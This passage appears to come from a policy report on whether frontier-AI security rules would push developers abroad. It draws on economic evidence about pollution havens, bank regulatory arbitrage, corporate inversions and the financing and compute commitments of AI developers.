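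Models used only inside a company are a more serious problem for market rules. Thiergart and colleagues expect frontier models to create more value by automating AI research inside the company than by serving customers. A developer could train its strongest model abroad, use it there to design better products, and sell only a weaker model in the United States. The weaker model might meet every American requirement while regulators never saw the stronger one.

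It is not clear how far the AI Act covers such models. Ansari cites a legal analysis concluding that the Act applies to internal use with only narrow exceptions. Yew and colleagues point to an exemption for systems used solely for scientific research and development, which doesn't clearly exclude commercial research. A model that only does AI research seems likely to fit that exemption. In any case, the Act probably wouldn't apply to a foreign developer that trained and used a model entirely outside the EU, unless people in the EU used the model's output.

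A government could narrow this gap by making access to its market conditional on what a company does elsewhere. It could require every company that sells a frontier model in that market to disclose its stronger internal models and protect all copies of their weights, wherever it keeps them. Such a rule would be harder to enforce than to write, because American inspectors cannot enter a Norwegian data centre without Norway's permission.

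### Common standards among allies

Norway would be more likely to give that permission if it had the same rules. Common standards would also reduce what a developer could save by moving. In the example, if an ally's rule cost 1.5 per cent of spending instead of nothing, moving there would save only 0.5 per cent, or $0.2 billion a year. Over ten years that is worth about $1.2 billion, less than the extra $2 billion the foreign data centre would cost.

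Some of the technical groundwork exists. IAPS found no security standard written specifically for AI data centres and urged Western governments to develop one in stages, starting with current best practice. In July 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which examines threats and gives basic recommendations. Thiergart and colleagues based their SL5 draft on an existing NIST list of security controls, so organisations that already use the list should find the draft easier to adopt.

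Countries would also have to accept each other's inspections. Ansari notes that international agreements can set up shared certification bodies and mutual recognition, which no country can do alone. A developer with sites in Britain and the United States could then pass one audit instead of two. But the SL5 draft lets a company's own chief security officer or site manager approve its facilities. An ally would probably want an independent inspector before relying on that approval.

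Even if a group of countries adopted identical rules, one of them could attract developers by enforcing the rules lightly, and countries outside the group could have no rules at all. IAPS expects limits on energy and permits to push many data centres outside the West, where they would be especially vulnerable to attack. It suggests that governments could include a security standard in their export requirements. If the United States licensed advanced chips only for data centres that met the standard, a developer could not avoid it just by building in a country that had not adopted it.

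Governments can also pay part of the cost. RAND found that security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care combined incentives with penalties. For AI, *AI Security Priorities* suggests shared funding, guaranteed government purchases and shared infrastructure. If the US government paid half the cost of the 2 per cent rule, but only at American sites, the saving from building abroad would fall from $4.9 billion to about $2.5 billion. That is only slightly more than the extra cost of the foreign site in the example, and a delay of a few months there would cancel the remaining gain.

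## Whether pollution rules moved factories abroad

Most AI rules are too new to show whether they drive developers abroad, but economists have studied the same question about factories for decades. Rich countries began to regulate industrial pollution heavily in the 1970s, and businesses and politicians have worried ever since that production would move to places with weaker rules. Early researchers found almost no sign of this. Later researchers, with better data, found that some production did move. The amounts were usually small but varied widely between industries.

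### The effect and the stronger hypothesis

The pollution haven effect is the finding that stricter environmental rules at home shift some trade or investment abroad, other things equal. The pollution haven hypothesis goes further, holding that when countries open up to trade, dirty industry moves to poor countries because their rules are lax. Cherniwchan, Copeland and Taylor (2013), in *Environmental Regulations and International Competitiveness*, point out that the hypothesis requires the effect but doesn't follow from it.

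Suppose a pollution rule adds 2 per cent to the cost of American steel. Steelmakers will probably lose some orders, which is called the pollution haven effect. But if cheap capital and skilled workers give them a 10 per cent cost advantage over producers in a poor country, the United States may still export steel to that country.

Most of the evidence is against the idea that pollution rules moved factories abroad. Levinson (2023), in *Are Developed Countries Outsourcing Pollution?*, finds that the mix of goods rich countries import has shifted towards cleaner industries. Taylor (2022), in *Is Globalization Environmentally Friendly?*, nevertheless lists as an established fact that rich countries increasingly outsource pollution to poorer ones. Both can be true because factories in poor countries pollute more than factories in rich countries when making similar goods. Growing trade can therefore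 raise pollution in poor countries even if the mix of goods gets no dirtier.

For AI, the pollution haven hypothesis would mean that frontier development ends up in the countries with the weakest rules, which few people expect. The dispute over security rules is about the pollution haven effect, or whether a particular rule would move some development that would otherwise have stayed.

### Why early studies found so little

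A well-known 1995 survey concluded that American environmental rules had imposed large costs on polluting industries without appreciably changing trade. The usual explanation was that these costs were still small compared with a factory's other expenses. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, cite figures showing that in 2005 the average American manufacturing plant spent 0.4 per cent of its turnover complying with environmental rules. The figure was about 1 per cent in pulp and paper, steel and oil refining. Differences in wages or transport costs could easily outweigh these compliance costs.

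Politics could also hide the effect of pollution rules on where factories locate. Governments may exempt important export industries, or be strict mainly with industries that cannot leave. A researcher who saw no factories leave under strict rules might then wrongly conclude that such rules never drive factories away. The same problem arises with AI developers if lawmakers soften proposed rules because developers threaten to leave.

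Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, argue that early studies missed the effect of pollution rules mostly because of how they measured it. Many compared different industries at a single point in time. By that comparison, the United States seemed to import dirty goods from Canada, a rich country with presumably strict rules, and clean goods from Mexico. This was probably because Canada has natural resources that suit dirty industries, while Mexico has cheap labour that suits cleaner ones. These advantages hid any effect of the rules.

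Factory departures also distort the cost figures. Imagine a sector with two industries of equal size, one spending 10 per cent of its value added on pollution control and the other 1 per cent. (Value added is the value of output minus the cost of bought-in materials.) The sector's average is 5.5 per cent. A new rule doubles both costs, and the dirty industry closes because of foreign competition. Only the clean industry remains, spending 2 per cent. The official figures show that pollution costs fell while imports rose, although the rule caused both changes.

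Levinson and Taylor dealt with the first problem by comparing each of about 130 American manufacturing sectors with itself over time, from 1977 to 1986. This removes the effect of any lasting advantage that Canada or Mexico had in a sector, and of any constant favouritism in the rules. A 1 per cent rise in a sector's pollution costs was associated with a 0.4 per cent rise in net imports (imports minus exports) from Canada and a 0.2 per cent rise from Mexico.

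To address the second problem, the two economists needed changes in pollution costs that a sector's own trade had not caused. American states set much of environmental policy, and sectors are spread differently across the states. So they predicted a sector's costs from the incomes of the states where it operated in 1977 and the pollution that other industries caused there. For example, a furniture maker's costs might change because of the paper mills in its state, which are unrelated to furniture imports. With this correction, the estimates rose to 0.6 per cent for Canada and 0.4 per cent for Mexico. The Canadian estimate is more reliable because the predictions for Mexico failed a common test of statistical strength.

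For the average sector, rising pollution costs accounted for an increase in net imports equal to about 10 per cent of the growth in trade with the two countries. That is large enough to matter to the companies concerned, but most of the very rapid growth in trade had other causes.

The sectors that faced the largest cost increases probably lost much more. In a draft of the same paper, Levinson and Taylor (2004) calculated that the effect equaled more than half of the growth in trade for the 20 hardest-hit industries. In the published version, they warn that estimates based on average industries may be inaccurate for extreme ones. That warning applies even more to frontier AI, because the heaviest proposed rules would cost far more than ordinary pollution control.

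### Which industries were footloose

A footloose industry is one that can change location cheaply. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005), in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, suspected that averages across all industries were hiding strong effects in the footloose ones. They used American data on 382 manufacturing industries from 1978 to 1992, and measured immobility in three ways:

- **Transport costs**, after allowing for distance. Cement is expensive to ship, so its makers have to stay near their customers.
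- **Plant costs**, meaning the value of an industry's buildings and other structures relative to its sales. Pulp mills and glassworks scored high, and book publishers scored low.
- **Agglomeration**, the advantage that companies gain from being near others in their industry, such as a shared pool of skilled workers. The measure was how tightly an industry clustered within the United States.

They then estimated how net imports responded when an industry's environmental costs rose relative to those of other industries.

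| Industries and trading partners | Rise in net imports when environmental costs rise by 10 per cent |
|---|---|
| Average industry, all countries | 0.4 per cent (not statistically significant) |
| Average industry, countries outside the OECD | About 2 per cent |
| Immobile industry, all countries | 0.4 per cent |
| Industry of middling mobility, all countries | About 2 per cent |
| Footloose industry, all countries | 3.2 per cent |

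The footloose industry in the last row was eight times as sensitive as the immobile one. When Ederington and colleagues tested all three kinds of immobility together, only plant costs still had a statistically significant effect. Agglomeration had no significant effect in any version of the test.

Higher American environmental costs had no significant effect on trade with members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, perhaps because those countries had similar rules or would soon adopt them. The result for other countries depends on how countries are grouped. When Ederington and colleagues sorted them by a direct ranking of environmental standards instead of OECD membership, the estimate for countries with low standards was less than half as large and no longer statistically significant.

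They also tested the common explanation that environmental costs are too small to matter. If that were right, industries with heavy pollution costs should have reacted most strongly when those costs rose, but they seemed to react less than other industries. The difference nearly disappeared once the economists accounted for immobility, which suggests that many dirty industries stayed because their plants were expensive to replace. High regulatory costs are therefore a poor predictor of whether an industry will leave, unless one also knows what leaving would cost.

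### How companies responded to tighter air rules

Trade figures cannot show whether a company moved its own production abroad or lost business to a foreign rival. Rema Hanna instead studied individual companies. Under the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, the US government lists the counties that exceed national limits on certain air pollutants. Polluting plants in those counties face much tougher rules than similar plants elsewhere. This let Hanna compare companies that had many plants under the tougher rules with companies in the same industry and year that had few.

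Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, found that the rules led American multinationals to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 per cent and their foreign output by 9 per cent. (FDI, or foreign direct investment, includes a company's spending on its own factories abroad.) A working paper version, Hanna (2006), put the increase at only about 0.6 per cent of the multinationals' domestic assets in polluting industries.

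These figures could understate the effect of a uniform national rule, because a company could escape the tougher rules by moving to another American county instead of abroad. Earlier research had found that companies preferred to put new plants in the less regulated counties. But Hanna left out companies that never produced abroad in the period, so the percentages probably overstate how much American industry as a whole reacted.

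The companies mostly expanded in countries where they already operated. Hanna found no sign that tougher rules led them to start new foreign investments or enter more countries. Large companies accounted for most of the increase. Foreign output rose faster than foreign assets, which suggests the companies ran existing foreign plants closer to capacity. They did not favour developing countries, contrary to the pollution haven hypothesis.

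Battery recycling is a clearer case of work moving to a country with weaker rules. In January 2009 the United States cut its limit on lead in the air to a tenth of the old level, while Mexico kept a limit equal to the old American one. Most of the American plants with lead levels above the new limit recycled lead-acid batteries, the kind found in cars. In 2007 only seven companies ran the fifteen American battery recycling plants.

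Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2021) found in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* that American exports of used batteries to Mexico had been roughly flat since 2005. Exports began to climb within months of the new limit and had quadrupled by the end of 2014. Value added at Mexican recycling plants grew by 243 per cent between 2008 and 2013, compared with 62 per cent in the previous five years. In similar Mexican industries, value added fell slightly.

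The American industry shrank but survived. Five of the fifteen plants had closed by the end of 2014, and the country's output of recycled lead was 13 per cent lower than in 2007, but one company opened a new plant in South Carolina. The air near the affected American plants became much cleaner, but some of the harm moved to Mexico with the work. Within two miles of the Mexican plants, the share of babies with low birth weight rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.5 per cent, compared with areas slightly further away.

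Tanaka and colleagues call the equipment for reducing lead emissions costly, but they cite an estimate of $9.6 million a year for fourteen American plants combined, or less than $10 per tonne of lead the industry recycled. Either the estimate was too low, or a fairly small cost was enough to move work that was easy to relocate. They suggest that battery recycling may be unusual because used batteries and recovered lead are both relatively easy to transport.

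### Carbon prices and leakage

Lead from a recycling plant mainly harms people nearby, so Americans who lived beside one gained when it closed, wherever the work went. Carbon dioxide, however, has the same warming effect wherever it is emitted, so if a climate policy at home causes emissions to rise abroad, the rise cancels part of the policy's benefit. Economists call this rise carbon leakage.

Some dangers from AI are more like carbon emissions than lead pollution, because they can harm Americans wherever they originate. Criminals could use a stolen model to attack American hospitals no matter which country they stole it from.

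Carbon pricing can also cost much more than ordinary pollution control. The European Union's emissions trading system, which makes about 12,000 power plants and factories hold permits for their emissions, raised average material and fuel costs by an estimated 5 to 8 per cent in the power, cement, and iron and steel sectors.

Dechezleprêtre and Sato reviewed research on environmental rules in general and concluded that they can have adverse short-run effects on trade, employment, productivity and plant location, especially in some pollution- and energy-intensive sectors. But these effects are small compared with general trends in production. They also examined the Porter hypothesis, which holds that strict rules can pay for themselves by pushing companies to innovate. They found that rules encourage clean technology, but that the gains don't seem large enough to cover the regulated companies'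 costs. Security rules may likewise lead developers to invent better protections but still cost them money overall.

More recent studies of greenhouse gases reach different conclusions. Brunel and Levinson (2021), in *Globalization and Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, examined whether weak American climate rules had attracted carbon-heavy manufacturing from other countries, and found no evidence that such industries had moved to or from the United States. *Exporting Pollution*, a study of multinationals' carbon emissions in different countries, reports that companies based in countries with strict environmental policies do their polluting in countries with weaker ones. It attributes this mainly to tighter policies at home rather than to lax rules abroad.

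Both findings could be right, because multinationals can rearrange work among their own sites without changing a country's mix of industries. Similarly, national totals of AI investment or computing power could stay high even if individual developers moved their most heavily regulated work abroad.

The EU has softened its carbon price by giving some companies free permits, so low leakage under that system is weak evidence that leakage would be low without them. Since January 2026 the EU has also been phasing in a carbon charge on imports of certain goods, including steel and cement, so a European steelmaker that moved abroad would still face a carbon cost on what it sold in Europe. An AI rule that applies to whatever is sold in a country, wherever it was developed, works the same way. Neither the import charge nor such a rule helps domestic companies compete for customers in other countries.

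### How footloose frontier AI is

Transport costs are hardly a barrier to moving frontier AI abroad. An AI developer can send its weights over the internet, while battery recyclers had to pay to truck heavy batteries to Mexico. But transport costs were no longer significant once Ederington and colleagues accounted for plant costs, so the ease of copying a file may be a poor guide to whether a developer will move.

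The high cost of frontier data centres, by contrast, would be the strongest reason to expect developers to stay if AI followed the pattern of manufacturing.

Data centres may not make it as hard for AI developers to move as pulp mills do for paper companies, for two reasons. First, the study's measure counted buildings and other structures but left out machinery, and much of a data centre's cost is in its chips, which can be flown abroad and need replacing after a few years. Second, if a developer that rents its compute moves, the building's owner bears much of the loss, although a long lease could make leaving expensive for the developer too.

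AI development also seems less mobile because many of the best researchers work in a few cities. The manufacturing evidence doesn't support this idea, but it is a poor test because industries can cluster for other reasons, such as a local raw material. The most clustered industries in the study included carpet and yarn mills, and carpet makers may gain much less from having rivals nearby than AI researchers do.

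An American developer that moved abroad would probably choose a rich, friendly country such as Canada or Britain, and American pollution costs had no significant effect on trade with rich countries. That is reassuring only if those countries adopt similar security rules. If they don't, the better comparison may be Mexico, which was nearby, open to trade, and left its lead limit unchanged.

The evidence on Hanna's multinationals and the battery recyclers suggests that production moves most easily to places where companies already have capacity. Large AI developers could respond to a costly American rule by expanding the offices and data centre projects they already have abroad. Hanna found that the extra foreign assets equalled about 0.6 per cent of domestic ones. For a developer with $40 billion of American data centres, the same proportion would be $240 million. This reflects the modest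 average response to pollution rules, and a stricter security rule could produce a much larger one.

### Where the comparison fails

Pollution rules rarely stop a company from leaving. An American manufacturer that disliked the Clean Air Act could usually build a factory in Mexico without the US government's permission. Export controls could take that freedom away from an AI developer. Because the pollution studies measured companies that were mostly free to leave, they could overstate how much AI development would move if the government chose to block such moves.

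Battery recycling is a partial exception, because international rules on hazardous waste allowed the United States to export used batteries only to Canada and Mexico. Exports to Mexico, which had kept the looser lead limit, still rose sharply. Export controls that left a single well-equipped ally open to American developers might have a similar result.

Pollution rules and national security rules also impose different burdens. Levinson and Taylor measured the yearly cost of running pollution controls, and their data include nothing like a waiting period for new models or a ban on a training run.

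Some environmental rules mainly affect new projects. Dechezleprêtre and Sato cite research on the American cement industry, where air rules adopted in 1990 added $5 million to $10 million to the cost of building a plant but didn't change the cost of running one. IZA World of Labor's *Environmental regulations and business decisions* notes that companies may shift new investment to places with laxer rules even though compliance is usually a small part of their costs. AI developers build new capacity constantly, so they decide where to build far more often than cement makers do.

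The number of companies may be the most important difference. Hanna studied 2,235 multinationals, enough for an average increase of 5 per cent in foreign assets to be meaningful. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an average from manufacturing cannot predict what they would do. If there were six of equal size and one left, the country would lose a sixth of the industry, and the outcome might depend on one chief executive's judgement or one government's offer.

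Cherniwchan and colleagues listed industries with few companies among the areas that needed more research. Battery recycling, with its seven American companies, is the closest to such an industry in these studies and also the clearest example of displacement. But Tanaka and colleagues chose battery recycling partly because the rule changed sharply and good data were available, so their study doesn't show that small industries are generally quicker to move.

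## Whether money and legal seats move more easily than work

Moving a pulp mill means abandoning expensive machinery, but a bank can move a loan from New York to London by recording it in a different office's accounts. Finance therefore shows what companies do when changing their legal position costs almost nothing. Banks have often moved money and contracts out of reach of a rule this way, but much of the work has stayed where it was.

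### Banks that lent where rules were lighter

Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, tested whether banks send money towards countries with lighter rules. Their data covered the loans and other assets that banks from 26 countries held in 120 countries between 1996 and 2007. For each pair of countries, they calculated how fast the total grew each year and compared that with survey data on bank regulation.

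The average total grew by 2.9 per cent a year. Other things being equal, growth was 2.25 percentage points higher in the country with the fewest restrictions on banks' activities than in the country with the most. Banks from countries with strict rules were also more likely to open branches or subsidiaries in countries with lighter ones.

Those differences are large compared with the average of 2.9 per cent, but creditors' legal rights mattered more than light rules. A one standard deviation improvement in those rights was associated with inflows growing about 6 percentage points faster. Differences in regulation also mattered much more when the receiving country was rich and protected property well. If AI developers behave like banks, a lightly regulated Britain or Canada would attract them far more than a country with no rules and unreliable courts.

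The study doesn't show how much of this money fell outside the banks' home rules. A foreign subsidiary's lending falls largely under the rules of the country where it operates, while a loan made directly from head office stays under the home country's rules. The study's figures combine the two. They also classify banks by nationality, so an American bank's London office counts as American.

Home rules can also change how a bank behaves abroad. *When the cat’s away the mice will play* (Ongena, Popov and Udell) examined lending by 155 banks to 9,613 companies in 16 countries. Banks had lower lending standards abroad when their home country restricted their activities more tightly and, to a lesser degree, when it required them to hold more capital. The effects were stronger where supervision at home was less efficient. Popov warned in *Does regulation at home affect bank risk-taking abroad?*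 (2012) that reducing risk in one market may push it into another.

Banks also lent more loosely abroad when their home country made it easy for new banks to open, perhaps because competition had cut their profits at home. Pressure on profits may therefore matter as much as regulation. The AI equivalent of this looser lending would be a developer that carefully tests the models it releases in the United States and releases less tested ones elsewhere, without moving its laboratory.

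Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, studied 916 deals in which a bank bought a majority of a foreign bank. They found that the buyers tended to come from countries with stronger regulation than the banks they bought. Karolyi concluded that some forms of regulatory arbitrage may be no cause for concern. For example, a well-supervised buyer may improve a badly supervised bank.

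### Dollars booked in London and Nassau

A Eurodollar is a dollar deposit in a bank outside the United States. From the 1930s to the 1980s, the US Federal Reserve capped the interest that American banks could pay on many deposits. It also made them set aside part of their deposits as reserves. Neither rule covered dollars deposited in London, so from the late 1950s depositors moved money there to earn more interest. American banks opened London branches to compete for it.

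Some bankers moved to London, which became the centre of the market. But by the 1970s American banks were also recording large sums at "shell branches" in the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands. These had little more than an address and a set of accounts, and staff in New York did the work. In 1981 the Federal Reserve exempted similar accounts from the reserve rule, letting banks keep them inside the United States for business with foreigners. Some of the Caribbean business then came back to New York, again without many people moving.

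The legal location of a deposit could still matter a great deal. In January 1986 President Reagan used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to freeze Libyan assets, including dollars at the foreign branches of American banks. A Libyan state bank sued Bankers Trust, a New York bank, in London. In 1987 an English judge ruled that English law governed the London account and ordered Bankers Trust to pay about $292 million.

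The customer avoided an American security order by keeping its account in London, but Bankers Trust, which had its head office in New York, faced contradictory demands from two countries. An AI developer that moved its legal seat but kept its American laboratories would be in much the same position as the bank.

### Swaps traded in New York and booked in London

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments, such as a fixed rate of interest for a variable one. In the 2008 financial crisis, the American insurer AIG nearly collapsed because of contracts that its London office had sold, and the US government rescued it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 then required banks to put many swaps through clearing houses and registered trading platforms.

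In 2013 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the main American regulator of swaps, issued guidance that its rules covered a bank's foreign subsidiary if the American parent guaranteed the subsidiary's debts, so several large banks removed the guarantees. A swap between a New York bank's London subsidiary and a French bank could then avoid many of the rules, even if a trader in Manhattan had negotiated it. Reuters reported in 2015 that some American swaps markets had lost 95 per cent of their trading volume in less than two years.

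The Commission's staff tried to apply some of the rules to any swap that people in the United States had arranged. Industry groups objected, the staff repeatedly postponed the policy, and the Commission abandoned it in 2020. A 2016 rule lasted longer. It extended the Commission's collateral requirements to foreign subsidiaries whose results appear in an American parent's consolidated accounts. A bank can cancel a guarantee quickly, but it can't stop consolidating its London subsidiary without giving up control of it.

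An AI developer could try something similar. Suppose Congress required tests for every model that an American company trains. The developer might have a London subsidiary rent the data centre and own the weights, while researchers in San Francisco designed the model and supervised the training. If the law applied only to the company that owned the weights, the developer might avoid it without moving any researchers. If the law covered foreign subsidiaries or work done in the United States, the developer would still have to test the model.

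### Foreign companies and American stock exchanges

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, made companies listed in the United States spend much more on financial controls and audits. Many people in finance predicted that foreign companies would list in London instead.

*Regulation and Bonding* (Piotroski and Srinivasan, 2008) compared foreign companies' choices between American and British exchanges from 1995 to 2006. Large companies were as likely to choose the United States after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 as before, once the economists accounted for differences between the companies. Small companies became less likely to choose Nasdaq over London's junior market, probably because the fixed cost of compliance was a bigger burden for them.

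*Has New York Become Less Competitive than London in Global Markets?* (Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, 2009) found that foreign listings had fallen on both London's main market and the American exchanges. Changes in the kinds of companies seeking a listing explained the fall, leaving no American shortfall to attribute to the act. Foreign companies listed in New York were also valued more highly than similar companies without a foreign listing, while those on London's main market were not. The two studies' findings differ mainly for small companies, which have little in common with a frontier developer.

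Some foreign companies left American stock markets, especially after regulators made leaving easier in 2007. In *Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?* (2010), Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz found that most of these companies no longer needed outside money to grow, and that compliance costs were a weaker explanation. The companies' share prices tended to fall when they announced they were leaving, which suggests that investors valued the American rules.

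### Corporate inversions

In a corporate inversion, an American company becomes a subsidiary of a new foreign parent, usually to pay less tax. Its managers, factories and customers can all stay in the United States. The manufacturer Ingersoll-Rand, for example, moved its legal seat from New Jersey to Bermuda in 2001 but kept running its business from New Jersey.

In 2004 Congress made it harder for American companies to reduce their taxes by putting themselves under a new foreign parent. If the American company's old shareholders own at least 80 per cent of the new parent, the United States generally taxes the parent as an American company. If they own between 60 and 80 per cent, the parent counts as foreign but loses some of the tax benefits. These rules don't apply if the company does substantial business in the new home country, which later regulations defined as having at least a quarter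 of its staff, pay, assets and income there.

Companies responded by merging with foreign businesses large enough to bring their old shareholders' stake in the combined company below 80 per cent. In 2015 Medtronic, a maker of pacemakers, bought the Irish company Covidien and became legally Irish. Medtronic's former shareholders owned about 70 per cent of the combined company. Its working headquarters stayed in Minnesota, and the US Food and Drug Administration still regulated every pacemaker it sold to American hospitals. The Treasury tightened its rules several times. In April 2016, two days after the last change, Pfizer abandoned a $160 billion merger with Allergan, another legally Irish company.

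The same test would make a tax inversion very hard for a large AI developer. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its offering price, according to *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Ortutay, 2026). To bring its shareholders' stake in a merged company below 80 per cent, it would need a foreign partner worth more than $375 billion. Getting below 60 per cent would take a partner worth more than $1 trillion, and very few foreign companies are that large. The other route would require it to move real work, because it would have to put a quarter of its staff and assets in one foreign country.

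However, these rules cover only tax, so a developer with a new Irish parent company could be American for tax purposes and Irish for every other purpose. If Congress wanted a security law to keep applying to companies that move abroad, it would have to write a similar test into that law.

### Where AI developers have their seats and listings

Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware public benefit corporations, which lets their directors weigh a public purpose against profit. Anthropic's directors must consider shareholders' returns, the people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Directors could cite those duties as a reason to keep the company under strict safety rules, or to move it out of a country whose government was pressing it to drop safeguards.

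Incorporation in Delaware does little to keep a company in the United States. Delaware law lets a corporation convert into a foreign company if its board and the holders of a majority of the votes approve. Moving between states is even easier. Tesla's shareholders voted in June 2024 to move its legal seat from Delaware to Texas, months after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. Tesla's factories stayed where they were, and federal law applied to the company as before.

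Capital gives the developers a stronger reason to stay. Anthropic's offering grew to $93.5 billion after the banks used an option to buy more shares, and the company received $91.6 billion of that before fees. Anthropic (2026) also announced a private sale of $26 billion in shares to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. OpenAI has also chosen to list in the United States. It filed confidentially on 8 June, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026), and had published no prospectus by mid-November.

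The foreign companies that left American markets mostly had little need for new money, but Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it has raised. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts its total purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. The $117.6 billion that Anthropic raised in November would cover that, but the company expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. A second listing in London, which British officials proposed, would add to its American investors rather than replace them.

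### Investors who are also suppliers

The largest outside investors in Anthropic also sell it computing power. In June Google held about 14 per cent of the company, and Fortune (2026) reported estimates that put Amazon's stake in the mid-to-high teens. Those estimates may have been too high, because a contract caps Amazon's stake at 12 per cent (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

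Google and Amazon have few votes in Anthropic, but they can influence it through the terms of their funding. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. If Anthropic moved abroad and lost customers, it might also lose access to that money when it needed it. Amazon had invested $18 billion by the end of June. Another $15 billion was available under a financing agreement that linked payments to computing capacity.

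Broadcom, a chip supplier, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes (a form of debt) from Anthropic instead of cash rent for equipment. The notes carry 9 per cent interest, or 13 per cent if issued during a breach of the agreement. Lenders often insist on approving any change in a borrower's legal seat or control. If a move abroad counted as a breach, it could make Anthropic's debt more expensive.

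The cloud companies also bring customers to Anthropic. Their online marketplaces supplied 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). That was about $7.8 billion in six months. Anthropic could sell directly to many of those customers, but rebuilding that much business would take time.

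Its main computing contracts stretch well into the next decade. 每经网's *Anthropic披露巨额算力采购承诺* (2026), a Chinese news report on the October prospectus, gives these amounts:

| Supplier | Amount | End of the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 |
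| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 |
| Broadcom (equipment lease) | About $161.2 billion, before interest | Five-year term |

A later version of the prospectus raised Google's minimum to $121.3 billion. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, but only as they deliver it (Sean 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It can end a contract if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Moving its headquarters to Dublin would not cancel any of these commitments.

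OpenAI has made even larger commitments. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in signed contracts, including about $300 billion with the American software company Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. The tally is based partly on suppliers' disclosures. Most of OpenAI's cancellation terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the total it could cancel.

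These contracts tie the developers more to American companies than to sites in the United States. Every supplier in the table has its headquarters in the United States except Nscale, which is British. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft own data centres in many countries, and a developer whose contract let it choose the site could spend its required minimum in Finland or Australia.

### Exit taxes and foreign investment review

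Several US rules work like an exit tax on companies, though there is no single exit tax. If an American company transfers its model weights and research to a foreign affiliate in exchange for shares, tax law generally treats the transfer as a sale paid for in yearly royalties. The company owes tax on those royalties for as long as the property stays useful, even though nobody actually pays them. Royalties of $10 billion a year would mean $2.1 billion a year in tax at the 21 per cent federal rate, before any deductions.

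Model weights lose value quickly, though, so a developer could leave its old models in America and have a foreign subsidiary pay for the next one and own it from the start. Technology companies have long done something similar for tax reasons. Irish subsidiaries paid part of the cost of research in California and in return owned the foreign rights to the results. The subsidiary usually has to pay for any existing research it builds on, and companies and tax authorities often disagree about what that research is worth.

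Shareholders and founders can face tax bills too. American shareholders often owe tax on their gains when they exchange their shares for those of a new foreign parent, as Medtronic's shareholders did. Founders who moved abroad would still owe American tax while they remained citizens. If they gave up their citizenship, the government would usually tax them as though they had sold all their shares the day before.

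A foreign buyer would also face the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign takeovers and some smaller investments in sensitive technology. The president can block a deal on its advice. The committee's rules depend partly on who owns the buyer. A sale of control to a Gulf state fund would fall under its review. Moving a company's legal seat abroad could fall outside it, because a new foreign parent that still belonged mostly to Americans might not count as foreign.

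Broadcom moved its legal seat to the United States with national security review in mind. In 2017 its senior managers worked in California, but it was legally based in Singapore, so its takeovers of American companies needed approval from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. That November it announced that it would become an American company again, then made a hostile bid for the American chipmaker Qualcomm. President Trump blocked the bid on security grounds in March 2018, and Broadcom completed its move in April.

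### Gulf money and other state funds

Private investors outside the United States could not easily replace the capital that American markets provide. Stanford's 2025 AI Index put private investment in American AI companies at $109.1 billion in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. Those figures count money by where the company is based, so some of the American total came from foreign investors. Daniel Abbou of Germany's AI industry association told DW that raising money to grow was the biggest problem for the 600 companies he represents, and that this drove many of them to the United States.

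State funds have much more to spend. The biggest funds in the Gulf together manage very roughly $5 trillion. The $451.6 billion that Anthropic expects to incur by the end of 2030 is about 9 per cent of that. Investing that much in one company would be extraordinary but not impossible. Norway's fund is larger than any in the Gulf, but its rules keep most of its money in listed shares and bonds spread across the world, so it is unlikely to pay for a single company's move.

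Gulf funds already invest in American AI developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investor, has put money into OpenAI and Anthropic, and Qatar's state fund has invested in Anthropic. In a July 2025 message to Anthropic staff that Wired published, Amodei defended seeking Gulf money but worried that the hope of further investment could give those governments influence over the company. That influence would be far greater if a developer moved to one of those countries and its government paid for the data centres. A company that left to escape political pressure in Washington might therefore be no better off.

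The Gulf governments also have a lot to lose by helping an American company leave against Washington's wishes. They need American licences for advanced chips, and much of their wealth is in American assets. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, cut its ties with Chinese technology suppliers under American pressure before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. A Gulf fund could pay for new data centres that the US government had approved, but paying for a company to leave in defiance of Washington would put the fund's other American business at risk.

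### Which legal moves would escape a security rule

Like moving the work itself, changing a company's legal position helps only against rules that depend on what has changed.

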